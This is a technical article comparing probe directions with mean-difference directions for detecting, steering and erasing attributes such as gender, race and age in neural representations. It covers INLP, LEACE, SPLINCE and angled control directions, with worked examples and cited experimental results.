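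The probe's normal vector can also be closer to the attribute's own direction than the mean difference is. If the age difference raises feature 2 by 0.8, the mean difference is 39 degrees off, but the probe's normal, Σ⁻¹δ, is proportional to (1, 0), which lies exactly along feature 1. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers. The probe's weights behave like regression coefficients, which describe the effect of one variable with the others held fixed.

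The standard remedy is to balance the training data by selecting or weighting examples so that the men and women have the same ages. If the spread within each group stays the same, this restores δ to (1, 0), which corrects the mean difference. The probe is still wrong because the features still have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, so its weights return to (1, −0.8), with the second feature cancelling noise in the first.

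It also works only for characteristics that someone recorded. Some correlates are hard to classify. Chest anatomy differs between the sexes, and the purpose of the edit determines whether it counts as part of the sex information or as a separate nuisance. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about brain processes, which may occur together naturally or because of a badly designed experiment, and researchers cannot tell which by analysing the recordings.

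Balancing the probe's data does not change the model, which may have learned from unbalanced data to use one feature for both the protected attribute and a characteristic correlated with it. If so, no choice of examples for the probe will give separate directions for the two.

Removing a direction found from balanced data may not hide the attribute in an unbalanced population. Suppose a researcher finds (1, 0) from balanced data and projects it out, but the system then serves a population in which women are older and score 0.8 higher on feature 2. A classifier can still identify sex with 66% accuracy from feature 2 alone. To hide sex in that population, the researcher would have to remove the unbalanced mean difference, which includes the effect of age. Isolating sex from age requires the balanced mean difference instead, so one direction generally can't serve both purposes.

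### Comparisons where the true direction is known

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested both kinds of direction on image classifiers, using attributes they had inserted. They added a timestamp to some images of skin cancer, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They then ran the same image through the network with and without the attribute to measure the true change in its representation.

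The mean difference was closer to the true change than an SVM's weights in all 13 convolutional layers of the network examined most closely, and on all three datasets. However, the SVM separated the images better. Rescaling the features brought the SVM's weights closer to the true change, but never as close as the mean difference.

The team then retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising sensitivity to the estimated direction. In VGG16, an attribution method traced 0.62 of the decision to the timestamp before retraining. That share fell to 0.26 with the mean difference, but only to 0.55 with the SVM's weights. In two other networks, neither direction made much difference (0.30 to 0.28 at best, and 0.55 to 0.52), so a more accurate direction doesn't ensure a successful correction.

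### Comparisons by what the edit does

For most attributes in language models, nobody knows the true direction, so researchers compare directions by their effects. An early example is Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which introduced "mass-mean probing", a method based on the mean difference, and found that it identified the direction separating true from false statements better than other linear probes did. This and other work from that year led many researchers to prefer mean differences for steering, which means shifting representations to change a model's output.

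*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a blog post from the same year, compared directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat for how pleasant a described situation is. The logistic regression direction classified best, with about 83% accuracy, but in later layers it steered the model's text significantly less well than most other directions. Projecting it out made no visible difference to the accuracy of a newly trained classifier, while projecting out the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasure. Random directions already classified the pairs with about 60% accuracy, so a direction can predict this label without being closely related to it.

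*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a result about pairs of representations, one with the desired behaviour and one without. If the same vector is added to every undesired representation, the mean difference between the pairs brings them closest to their partners in average squared error. This follows almost directly from the choice of squared error, which an average always minimises. The theorem does not address what the model does with the moved representation.

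Im and Li's experiments are more informative. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or accepting correction. Steering with the mean difference produced the target answer more often on all seven, averaging 75% compared with 57% for a classifier's weights. Part of this advantage may come from the length of the step. Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector by the spread of the data along it and multiplied it by at most 3, and in their own illustration such a vector is much shorter than the ideal length.

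Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing each direction's steering effect at the same small side effect, measured by how much the edit disturbed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, using the whole family of directions from the probe's to the mean difference.

The best detectors were near λ = 1, where λ is measured in units of the average variance within a group. Their AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were between λ = 10 and λ = 316, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the λ = 1 direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

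A simple calculation accounts for much of this. If the model responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference, the effect is proportional to the cosine between the two directions. At the probe end, that cosine was 0.25 to 0.46. The probe direction disturbed unrelated text less, so the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this wasn't enough to offset the low cosine. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept, though it underestimated the effect of the probe end for sentiment and throughout in Gemma.

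Pan and colleagues studied four values, including factual accuracy and social justice, in answers to questions about climate change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe directions were nearly perpendicular to the contrast directions used for steering, with mean absolute cosines of 0.025 to 0.037 across layers. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of 0.012.

But the two sets of directions came from different comparisons. The probes learned to detect whether a question involves a value. Each contrast direction was the difference between the model's mean representation when it answered as someone who holds the value and its mean representation when it answered normally. There is no strong reason to expect the directions to align, even with perfect data and uncorrelated features, so the figure can't be attributed to noise cancelling.

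Pan and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that the probe directions are "causally inert". They scored each edit by how often a judge saw more emphasis on the intended value than in the unedited answer, minus the same figure for the other values. In a smaller Llama model, the probe directions scored 5.8 percentage points and the contrast directions 5.9. The contrast directions scored higher, at 14.0, only after a correction for their overlap with one another.

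None of these comparisons used sex, race or age as the edited attribute. The algebra still applies to these attributes, but the angle between the probe's normal vector and the attribute's own direction depends on the data, so researchers have to measure it for each model and layer.

### Where the probe direction is good enough, or better

The probe is the right tool for finding out whether an attribute is present. In the two-feature example, it is correct 80% of the time, compared with 69% for the mean difference, and the gap in Sadeghi and Becker's AUROCs is larger. An auditor who relied on the mean difference could miss an attribute that a better linear classifier would detect easily. Pahde and colleagues likewise recommend classifier weights for deciding whether something appears in an image.

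The probe direction is also the natural choice for testing or fooling one particular probe, because a shift along it changes that probe's score with the shortest step.

The two directions coincide if the researcher first whitens the representations, transforming them so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each group. Whitening still involves a choice between the original directions, because projecting out the shared direction in the whitened coordinates and transforming back removes the group difference by shifting each person's representation along δ. The probe's weights determine the size of each shift. In the example, this edit subtracts a multiple of (1, 0) that depends on both features.

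Even without whitening, the probe direction sometimes steers as well as the mean difference. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, the best sentiment probes had 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect of the mean difference, and some directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. Most of that advantage disappeared when the directions were estimated from the same short texts that were later steered, so it may have come from the mismatch between the texts. The probe direction's performance was more robust for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Among questions that Qwen had been getting wrong with low consistency, pushing towards "unknown" along the probe direction raised the share it declined by 28 percentage points, compared with 30 for the mean difference. Both increases were 18 points in Gemma, and only Llama showed a clear gap, with 32 points for the probe and 44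 for the mean difference.

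## How much of the attribute is left after the edit

Measuring how much of the attribute is left requires training a new probe on the edited representations. The original probe can't tell the groups apart after everyone is moved to its boundary, but the researcher designed the edit to have that effect, so it is little evidence that the attribute is gone. In the two-feature example, a retrained probe was still right 59% of the time.

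### A new probe and new people

The researcher finds the direction using one set of people, then applies the same edit to everyone. They train a new probe on edited representations and measure its accuracy on people who weren't used to find the direction or train the probe. They compare that accuracy with what they would get by always guessing the larger group, which isn't necessarily 50%.

Testing on new people matters because the estimated direction has sampling error. In the earlier example of 768 independent features, the best linear classifier reaches 84%. If a researcher estimates the mean-difference direction from 100 people per group and projects it out, the two groups' averages become identical within that sample, and a logistic probe retrained on the same people does no better than chance. But the estimated direction is typically about 63 degrees from the true one, so the best linear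 classifier would still get 81% of new people right. With 10,000 people per group, it would get 58% right.

### Train, project, repeat

An obvious response to a surviving attribute is to edit again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Project every representation along the probe's direction.
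3. Train another probe on the projected representations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so with two groups every round removes one more dimension.

The method grew out of a dispute about word vectors. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a few gender directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that this only covered up the bias. As Ravfogel and colleagues recount, words that had leaned male still clustered together after the edit, and so did words that had leaned female.

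Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of the edit on vectors for male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Before the edit, sorting the most gendered words into two clusters by algorithm reproduced the gender groups perfectly; afterwards, the agreement score was 0.31%. But professions largely kept their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its 100 nearest words only fell from 0.85 to 0.73, so "chemist", for example, may still sit among other science words that used to lean male.

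Removing learned directions eliminated much more of the attribute than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier for the attribute scored 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7% after ten differences between word pairs such as "woman" and "man" were removed.

Editing individual coordinates works even worse. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method on face photographs encoded by CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in one shared space. The method finds the 100 coordinates (out of 512) most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. After this edit, a new linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 94.7% to 94.0%, and its accuracy on race and age also fell by less than a percentage point. The attribute is spread redundantly over the coordinates, so a probe can still predict it from the other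 412. Removing one INLP direction left the probe at 92.9%, removing five left it at 67.7%, and removing ten left it at 59.3%.

An attribute hidden across a whole population may still be readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of gender, which may be unreadable across all professions together but readable among nurses. So when they edited representations of biographies, they trained each round's probe on people from a single randomly chosen profession.

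### The case against probe-based removal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the probe itself makes removal unreliable. Even in a setting they made as favourable as possible to learning only the attribute's own features, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Projecting along its direction therefore damages those features and leaves part of the attribute behind, and further rounds do more damage.

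In the two-feature example, INLP removes the entire representation. The first round leaves one dimension, from which a probe can still predict the group slightly better than guessing. The second round deletes that dimension, which also destroys feature 2, even though it never differed between the groups.

In real cases, removal does less damage but still loses useful information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds of removal on biographies that the language model BERT had encoded as vectors of 768 numbers. A classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

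### One projection along the mean difference

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replace INLP's sequence of probes with projection along the mean-difference direction. This takes one projection for two groups, and one fewer than the number of groups in general. They repeated the word-vector experiment with all three classes of words, where guessing gives about 33% accuracy. A linear classifier scored 34.1% after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP, so mean projection removed linearly detectable gender information about as well with far fewer projections.

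Word vectors edited with INLP agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, which had seemed to be a side benefit of the method. Mean projection gave no such improvement until the team added random projections, so the improvement had nothing to do with gender.

As they point out, their method has a weakness because a few outliers can pull a group's average away from most of its members. Suppose that on some feature 100 men have the value 1, 99 women have the value 0, and one woman has the value 100. Both averages are 1, so there is no mean difference to remove, but a cut-off at 0.5 still sorts 199 of the 200 people correctly. A kind of median that resists outliers would avoid this, but it takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

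### LEACE and its theorem

An edit like this succeeds when no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's scores, such as the logistic loss that most probes minimise. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if all the groups have the same average representation.

For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, so replacing each member's score with the group average never increases the loss. If the groups have the same average representation, a linear classifier gives them the same average score, and a constant score does at least as well as the classifier. If the average representations differ, putting a small weight along the difference between them lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant.

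The theorem doesn't cover accuracy. In the outlier example, a logistic probe learns nothing, as the theorem requires, but the simple cut-off is still 99.5% accurate.

It follows that a linear edit works if and only if it sends the mean difference δ to zero. Many edits do, and they differ in where they put the representations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves them least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups it comes to

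h − [w · (h − m)/(w · δ)] δ,

where m is the average representation and w is the ideal probe's weight vector, Σ⁻¹δ. This is the edit that came up earlier under whitening.

In the two-feature example, δ = (1, 0) and w is proportional to (1, −0.8). LEACE replaces feature 1 with its best estimate from feature 2, while mean projection sets it to a constant. If both methods preserve the overall average, the average squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for mean projection.

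This answers part of the objection from Kumar and colleagues. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed all the linear information by deleting only 17. The two methods also gave different results about where BERT uses the information, since INLP harmed its word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Because INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to attribute its effect to the loss of part-of-speech information.

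The other part of the objection is still valid. If the women in the sample are older than the men, the mean difference partly reflects age, and LEACE removes that part too.

Equalising the group averages also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat the groups equally. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the BERT biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy dropped by two percentage points. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. One reason this can happen is that the gap compares men and women within a profession, whereas LEACE only equalises their averages across all professions combined.

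### Keeping the task label in place

LEACE does not account for the task the representations will be used for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), which, like LEACE, reduces the mean difference to zero but also preserves the covariance between the representations and a task label, such as the person's profession. Of the edits that do both, SPLINCE changes the representations least.

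Suppose that in the two-feature example the task label's covariances with the features are in the proportion 0.5 to 1. Measuring both features from their averages, and writing x₂ for the second, the three edits give:

| Edit | New feature 1 | New feature 2 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 0 | x₂ | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 0.8x₂ | x₂ | 0.61 |
| SPLINCE | 0.5x₂ | x₂ | 0.70 |

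All three outputs contain the same information, x₂. A linear classifier retrained on any of them can give x₂ any total weight, so the predictions end up the same. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for edits that delete the same directions, provided the retraining uses no penalty on large weights and has a unique best solution. Under those conditions, the choice between these methods makes no difference to someone who plans to retrain a linear classifier on stored embeddings.

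The choice of erasure method matters a great deal if the model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method, SAL. For two groups, SAL is the same as mean projection. They note that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

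Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on frozen models by measuring whether "he" or "she" follows a profession. They wanted to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, one extra point on a stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 before the edit and by about 0.8 after editing with SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.7 before the edit, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE lowered the factual multiplier from 19.0 to 13.4, and LEACE lowered it to 7.7. Preserving a covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved, and Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when it helps. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

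### What a neural network still finds

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a feature is normally distributed around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 3 for women. A linear score on this feature has an AUROC of 0.5, and none of the methods above would change anything because the means are equal. But the feature's distance from zero has an AUROC of 0.80, and a neural network with two hidden units can compute that distance.

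Real representations keep a lot of information about the attribute that linear classifiers miss. After INLP, a linear classifier predicted gender from the word vectors with 49.3% accuracy, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After mean projection, the network reached 81.6%. Oddly, a support-vector machine with a radial kernel did no better than chance on the INLP vectors, even though it is also nonlinear, so the failure of a single nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

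A more recent method, *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to divide its embedding into a Sensitive Space and a Fair Space, and gives the classifier only the Fair Space. A training penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the attribute, including nonlinear dependence. With frozen CLIP features, a linear probe predicted gender from the Fair Space with 50% to 64% accuracy, depending on the task, but a small neural network still reached 89% to 97%.

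A linear classifier can't use a purely nonlinear trace of the attribute, but further layers can, so whether the trace matters depends on what follows the edited representation. Shkabrii and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear final layers on predicting whether people in photographs were labelled attractive. Their method reduced the gap between how often the model gave men and women that label from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points with a linear final layer, and from 53.7 to 23.1 with a nonlinear one. In the linear case, a new linear probe could still predict gender from the Fair Space with 88.2% accuracy, slightly better than the 85.7% it achieved on an ordinary network's embedding. So a model's decisions can become much more equal while a probe can still predict the attribute accurately.

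It is possible to defeat neural-network probes, at a price. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, and compare it with two earlier nonlinear methods:

| Data and attribute | Nonlinear probe before | Nonlinear probe after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 99.4% | 54–59% | 80.0% | 51–66% |
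| Tweets, dialect as a stand-in for race | 88.0% | 54–57% | 75.8% | 67–74% |

Guessing gives 53.5% accuracy for gender and 50% for dialect, so the removal is nearly complete. The edit lowers task accuracy much more for the biographies, where the task is to name a profession and men and women are unevenly spread over professions. In the tweets, the task label (happy or sad) was balanced across dialects.

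Even these results cover only the probes that Saillenfest and Lemberger tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, no edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without severely damaging the representation. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

### What else the edit removes

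An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that removing an attribute harms the task more as the two become more strongly correlated. They trained a model to classify tweets as happy or sad, varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix. They then applied INLP, retrained the last layer, and measured the gap between dialect groups in how often the model correctly identified a tweet's sentiment.

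| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Accuracy before → after | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy wasn't worth keeping, because it came from using dialect as a shortcut to sentiment. But that can't explain the whole loss, because the edited model scores 0.75 with balanced data, where it has no such shortcut, and only 0.67 in the last row. The edit probably removed some information about sentiment too.

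Some errors are unavoidable with any method. Shkabrii and colleagues cite Zhao and Gordon's theorem that if a label is more common in one group than another, a classifier that shrinks this gap in its predictions must make errors. The two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap in label rates minus the gap in prediction rates. In the attractiveness task, those gaps are 40.0 and 18.3 points, so the error rates must sum to at least 21.7 points. These errors are measured against the labels, which may themselves be biased.

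Removing one protected attribute can also make another harder to predict. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for age from the CLIP vectors, a linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 94.7% to 55.5%. Removing ten directions for gender lowered it less, to 59.3%.

Spillover can also increase bias on another attribute. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, study systems that compare vectors by cosine, as CLIP does when matching a search phrase to pictures. They define a phrase's bias between two groups as the difference between its cosines with the two groups' directions. Projecting out gender shortens the phrase's vector. If the race directions are perpendicular to the gender directions, their dot products with the phrase stay the same, but computing the cosines now means dividing by a smaller length. A vector of length 1 with a gender component of 0.6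 has length 0.8 after projection, so each of its racial biases grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the directions aren't perpendicular, projection also changes the dot products, which can add to the bias or reduce it.

WRING, an alternative to projection, replaces the deleted component with one of the same length that points equally towards each group, so the vector keeps its length and the perpendicular biases don't change. This doesn't remove the attribute in the sense used in this section, because the length of the old component is still in the vector. If that length differs on average between men and women, a new linear probe can use it to predict gender.

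The practical size of the problem is less clear than the algebra. Within a single search, shortening the phrase's vector scales its similarity to every picture by the same factor, so the shortening alone can't change the ranking. The ranking changes because gender no longer contributes to it and everything else counts for more. Gerych and colleagues found that projection changed the mix of groups in the top results more than WRING did, for attributes nobody was editing. But they plotted the absolute size of the change, which includes improvements as well as harm, and they note that projection doesn't always increase bias.

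They also edited gender in a hair-colour classifier and checked how this affected other attributes. The accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points with projection and to 4.1 with WRING. The gap between skin-tone groups rose from 5.3 to 6.4 points with projection and to 8.9 with WRING.

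## Controls at other angles: how they are built and what result to expect

If an edit along the probe direction changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be the attribute or just the disturbance of editing the representation at all. Researchers try to tell these apart by repeating the edit along control directions, which most of them draw at random. Controls at chosen angles from the probe direction are more informative, and simple trigonometry gives the result to expect.

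### Building a direction at a chosen angle

Let u be the probe direction in d dimensions. The construction has three steps:

1. Draw a vector z of d independent normal random numbers, which favours no direction over any other.
2. Subtract the component along u, which leaves z − (z · u)u, and divide by the length of the result. This gives v, a unit vector perpendicular to u.
3. For an angle θ, set c(θ) = cos θ u + sin θ v.

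Because u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, c(θ) also has length one and its dot product with u is cos θ, so the angle between c(θ) and u is θ.

In the earlier example, u = (0.6, 0.8). If the draw is z = (1, 0), then v = (0.8, −0.6) and the control at 30 degrees is (0.92, 0.39). In two dimensions, the only other possible v is (−0.8, 0.6). In three dimensions, the directions 30 degrees from u form a cone, and in hundreds of dimensions, a control can tilt away from u in hundreds of independent directions.

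For a shift, the angles test different things:

- **0 degrees** is the original edit. Running it through the same code as the controls checks the set-up.
- **30 degrees** is a realistic error. Gao and colleagues' retrained probes typically differed by about 26 degrees, so a conclusion that fails at 30 may depend on which examples were in the training set.
- **60 degrees** is a bad error, but the direction still has a good deal in common with u.
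- **90 degrees** has nothing in common with u. Any effect comes from the disturbance or from whatever v happens to contain.
- **180 degrees** is the opposite shift. An effect that comes from moving along u should change sign, while damage from a generic disturbance should not.

Projecting out a direction removes the same component as projecting out its opposite, so the edit at 180 degrees is the same as the edit at 0, and the useful range of angles ends at 90.

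A control direction perpendicular to the probe's can still contain information about the attribute. In the two-feature example, the groups had a gap of 0.62 along the perpendicular direction. A random v in a high-dimensional space will usually contain very little information about the attribute, but it can contain other information the model uses.

That is one reason to use many choices of v. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model's stories towards and away from a category of events labelled "social", and used one random perpendicular direction as the control. At two of the strengths tested, this control lowered the category's share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The probe direction had a much larger effect. At the weaker of those strengths, its results differed from the control's by 23.7 points one way and 17.8 the other. But with only one control, there is no way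 to know whether 7 points is typical of random directions or a fluke, and the paper calls it a limited control.

The number of controls also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If k out of B controls do at least as well as u, the usual p-value is

(k + 1)/(B + 1).

With ten controls, the p-value can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if u outperforms all of them. Testing several kinds of control, or several angles, requires more controls. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction with three kinds of control at a significance level of 0.01. With 100 controls of each kind, the smallest possible p-value after correcting for three comparisons was 3/101, or about 0.03, so the paper used 320 of each.

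It helps to use the same draws of v at every angle, so that differences between angles don't come from different draws. Including −v along with each v also removes one source of noise, and the next calculation shows why.

### The expected curve for a shift

Let f be some measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-odds it gives to admitting an applicant. The gradient g lists how fast f changes per unit change in each number of the representation. A short step of size α along a direction c changes f by about α(g · c), so the control at angle θ changes it by

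α(cos θ g · u + sin θ g · v).

Since v and −v are equally likely, the second term averages to zero over many draws, leaving cos θ times the effect of u. On average, a direction 30 degrees from u keeps 87% of the effect, and one 60 degrees from u keeps half. At 90 degrees the average effect is zero, and at 180 degrees the effect is fully reversed.

Small errors in a direction barely weaken a shift, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1, but errors can also be large. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions for one concept estimated from the same items in different prompt wordings. The average cosine between them was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Since a shift's effect scales with the cosine, a shift along one direction would have only 37% of the effect of an equal shift along another on whatever that second direction controls. Sampling error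 does not explain the gap, because directions estimated from separate halves of the items with the same wording agreed almost perfectly.

A researcher who runs the sweep and gets a neat cosine learns very little about u, because any direction with some effect produces the same curve around itself. The derivation doesn't depend on u having come from a probe for sex or race. If the researcher had started from a poor direction, 60 degrees away from a better one, the averaged effects would still peak at the poor direction and decline smoothly on either side, though the peak would be lower.

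A control that beats u tells the researcher more, and how much depends on the angle. Rearranging the formula, a control beats u when

g · v > tan(θ/2) × (g · u).

If the representation has 1,024 dimensions and the cosine between u and g is 0.15 (about what Luo and colleagues measured for their own steering direction), about one control in ten beats u at 30 degrees, one in 400 at 60 degrees, and fewer than one in a million at 90 degrees. If u pointed exactly along g, no control would beat it.

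If a control at 30 degrees occasionally changes the behaviour more than u does, that means only that u isn't the most efficient direction for changing it. This is expected, since the most efficient way to change an admissions score is presumably to change the qualifications. It is a much more serious problem if a control at 90 degrees changes the behaviour more than u does, because that control leaves the probe's reading unchanged.

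*CogBias* (2026) compared directions meant to reduce cognitive biases in two language models with perpendicular controls. The difference between the learned and perpendicular directions was not statistically significant in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. The learned directions reduced bias by 1.6% more overall, so they may have had a small effect of their own, but a shift in almost any direction would have produced most of the improvement.

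The researcher has to measure the behaviour outside the probe, because a shift along c(θ) changes the probe's score by exactly αL cos θ, regardless of which v is drawn or what the model does with the attribute. Plotting that score against the angle is therefore useful only for finding bugs.

### Projection is less forgiving

For projection, the relevant angle is between c and the mean difference δ, because a linear edit removes all the linear information only if it sends δ to zero. Deleting the component of δ along c leaves δ − (δ · c)c. If c is at an angle θ to δ, this remainder is sin θ times as long as δ, by Pythagoras.

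The table shows both rules. The last column assumes that the noise within each group is equal in all directions and that the group averages start two standard deviations apart. Under these assumptions, the best linear classifier is right 84% of the time before the edit.

| Error in the direction | Effect that a shift keeps (cos θ) | Group difference that projection leaves (sin θ) | Best linear accuracy after projection |
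|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 10° | 98% | 17% | 57% |
| 30° | 87% | 50% | 69% |
| 60° | 50% | 87% | 81% |
| 90° | 0% | 100% | 84% |

With an error of 30 degrees, a shift works nearly as well as it could, but a projection leaves half of the group difference, so a direction can be good enough for steering and still erase poorly. This is also why, in the previous section, projecting out a mean difference estimated from 100 people per group left 89% of the true difference and an accuracy of 81%: the estimate was typically 63 degrees off. The single projection used by Haghighatkhah and colleagues worked as well as many rounds of INLP because it is designed to match the top row of the table.

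The sine rule gives the length of the remaining difference regardless of the noise, but the expected accuracies depend on the noise. In the two-feature example, the probe direction is 39 degrees from δ, so projecting it out leaves sin 39° = 0.62 of the difference. With equal noise, accuracy would have been 70%, but it was 59% because the remaining direction is noisy.

The effect of a projection on behaviour follows another curve. Deleting the component of h along c changes f by about −(h · c)(g · c). Because c appears twice in this product, the effect averaged over v is proportional to cos² θ, apart from a remainder that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. A control at 30 degrees has 75% of the full effect, and one at 60 degrees has 25%. Someone who expected the effect to fall as cos θ might wrongly take this faster decline as a sign that u was special.

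### Why random directions are easy to beat

Controls drawn at random without fixing their angle effectively test only 90 degrees. The squared cosines of a direction with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared cosine is 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. In 1,024 dimensions, that is 0.03, so a typical random direction is within two degrees of perpendicular. The language models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine between 0.016 and 0.020.

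A random direction therefore overlaps very little with the correct direction, and even a badly wrong direction will outperform it. A direction 60 degrees from the correct one has a cosine of 0.5 with it, about 16 times the typical value for a random direction in 1,024 dimensions.

Removing a concept's direction can reduce the separation between classes much more than removing a random one. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and formality, in 29 language models. For each concept, Henry estimated the mean-difference direction from 250 pairs of sentences, projected it out, and measured how much closer together the two kinds of sentence were at the model's final layer. Projecting out the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The median ratio between the two reductions was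 about 2,550.

Henry warns against reading that ratio as the size of an effect. A random direction removes roughly 1/d of anything, where d is the model's width, so doubling the width doubles the ratio even if the concept direction's effect stays the same. A more reliable result is that the concept direction had a larger effect than all ten of its random controls in all 472 combinations of model and concept. This rules out the possibility that deleting any direction would have destroyed the separation, but it doesn't show what deleting a direction 40 degrees away would do.

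The comparison also left out 21 combinations, most of them in two GPT-2 models, in which deleting the concept direction did not reduce the separation. It measured separation inside the models, and Henry had designed but not run a test of the effect on their output.

Random controls caused the opposite problem in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023). The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences built so that the answer depends on only two features: the relation between two words (for instance, whether one is more general than the other), and whether the context preserves that relation or reverses it, as a negation does. The team used INLP to delete each feature from the last representation before the classifier, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

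Deleting a few random directions never affected accuracy on the task, but deleting the probes' own directions mostly didn't either. In one version of RoBERTa-large, a model with 1,024-dimensional representations, accuracy at reading the context feature fell by 46 percentage points, while task accuracy fell by 0.09. Deleting both features together changed task accuracy by 0.3 points. Deleting the correct answer itself lowered the accuracy of a probe for the answer by 37 points but the model's own accuracy by only 1.6, though in another version the model's accuracy fell by 16.5.

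These numbers probably mean that the representation holds several copies of the information and the edit removed too few of them, which is the explanation the paper favours. The standard reading would be that the model uses neither feature, but that is hard to believe when the two features determine the answer. When neither the edit nor its control has an effect, the comparison can't show whether the model doesn't use the attribute or the edit didn't fully remove it.

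The team learned more by reversing the edit, deleting everything except the probes' directions. Task accuracy rose steeply as they restored the directions for the two features combined, much faster than when they restored random ones. The directions for the context feature alone had only a small advantage over random directions.

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) also used random directions as controls for a protected attribute, gender, in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. They tested a model built on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors with sentence pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so the model should answer "neutral". They generated over two million such pairs from 164 occupations. Then they projected the difference between "he" and "she" out of all the vectors, retrained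 the model, and did the same with eight random directions.

| Measure | Original vectors | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed (average of eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "neutral" | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
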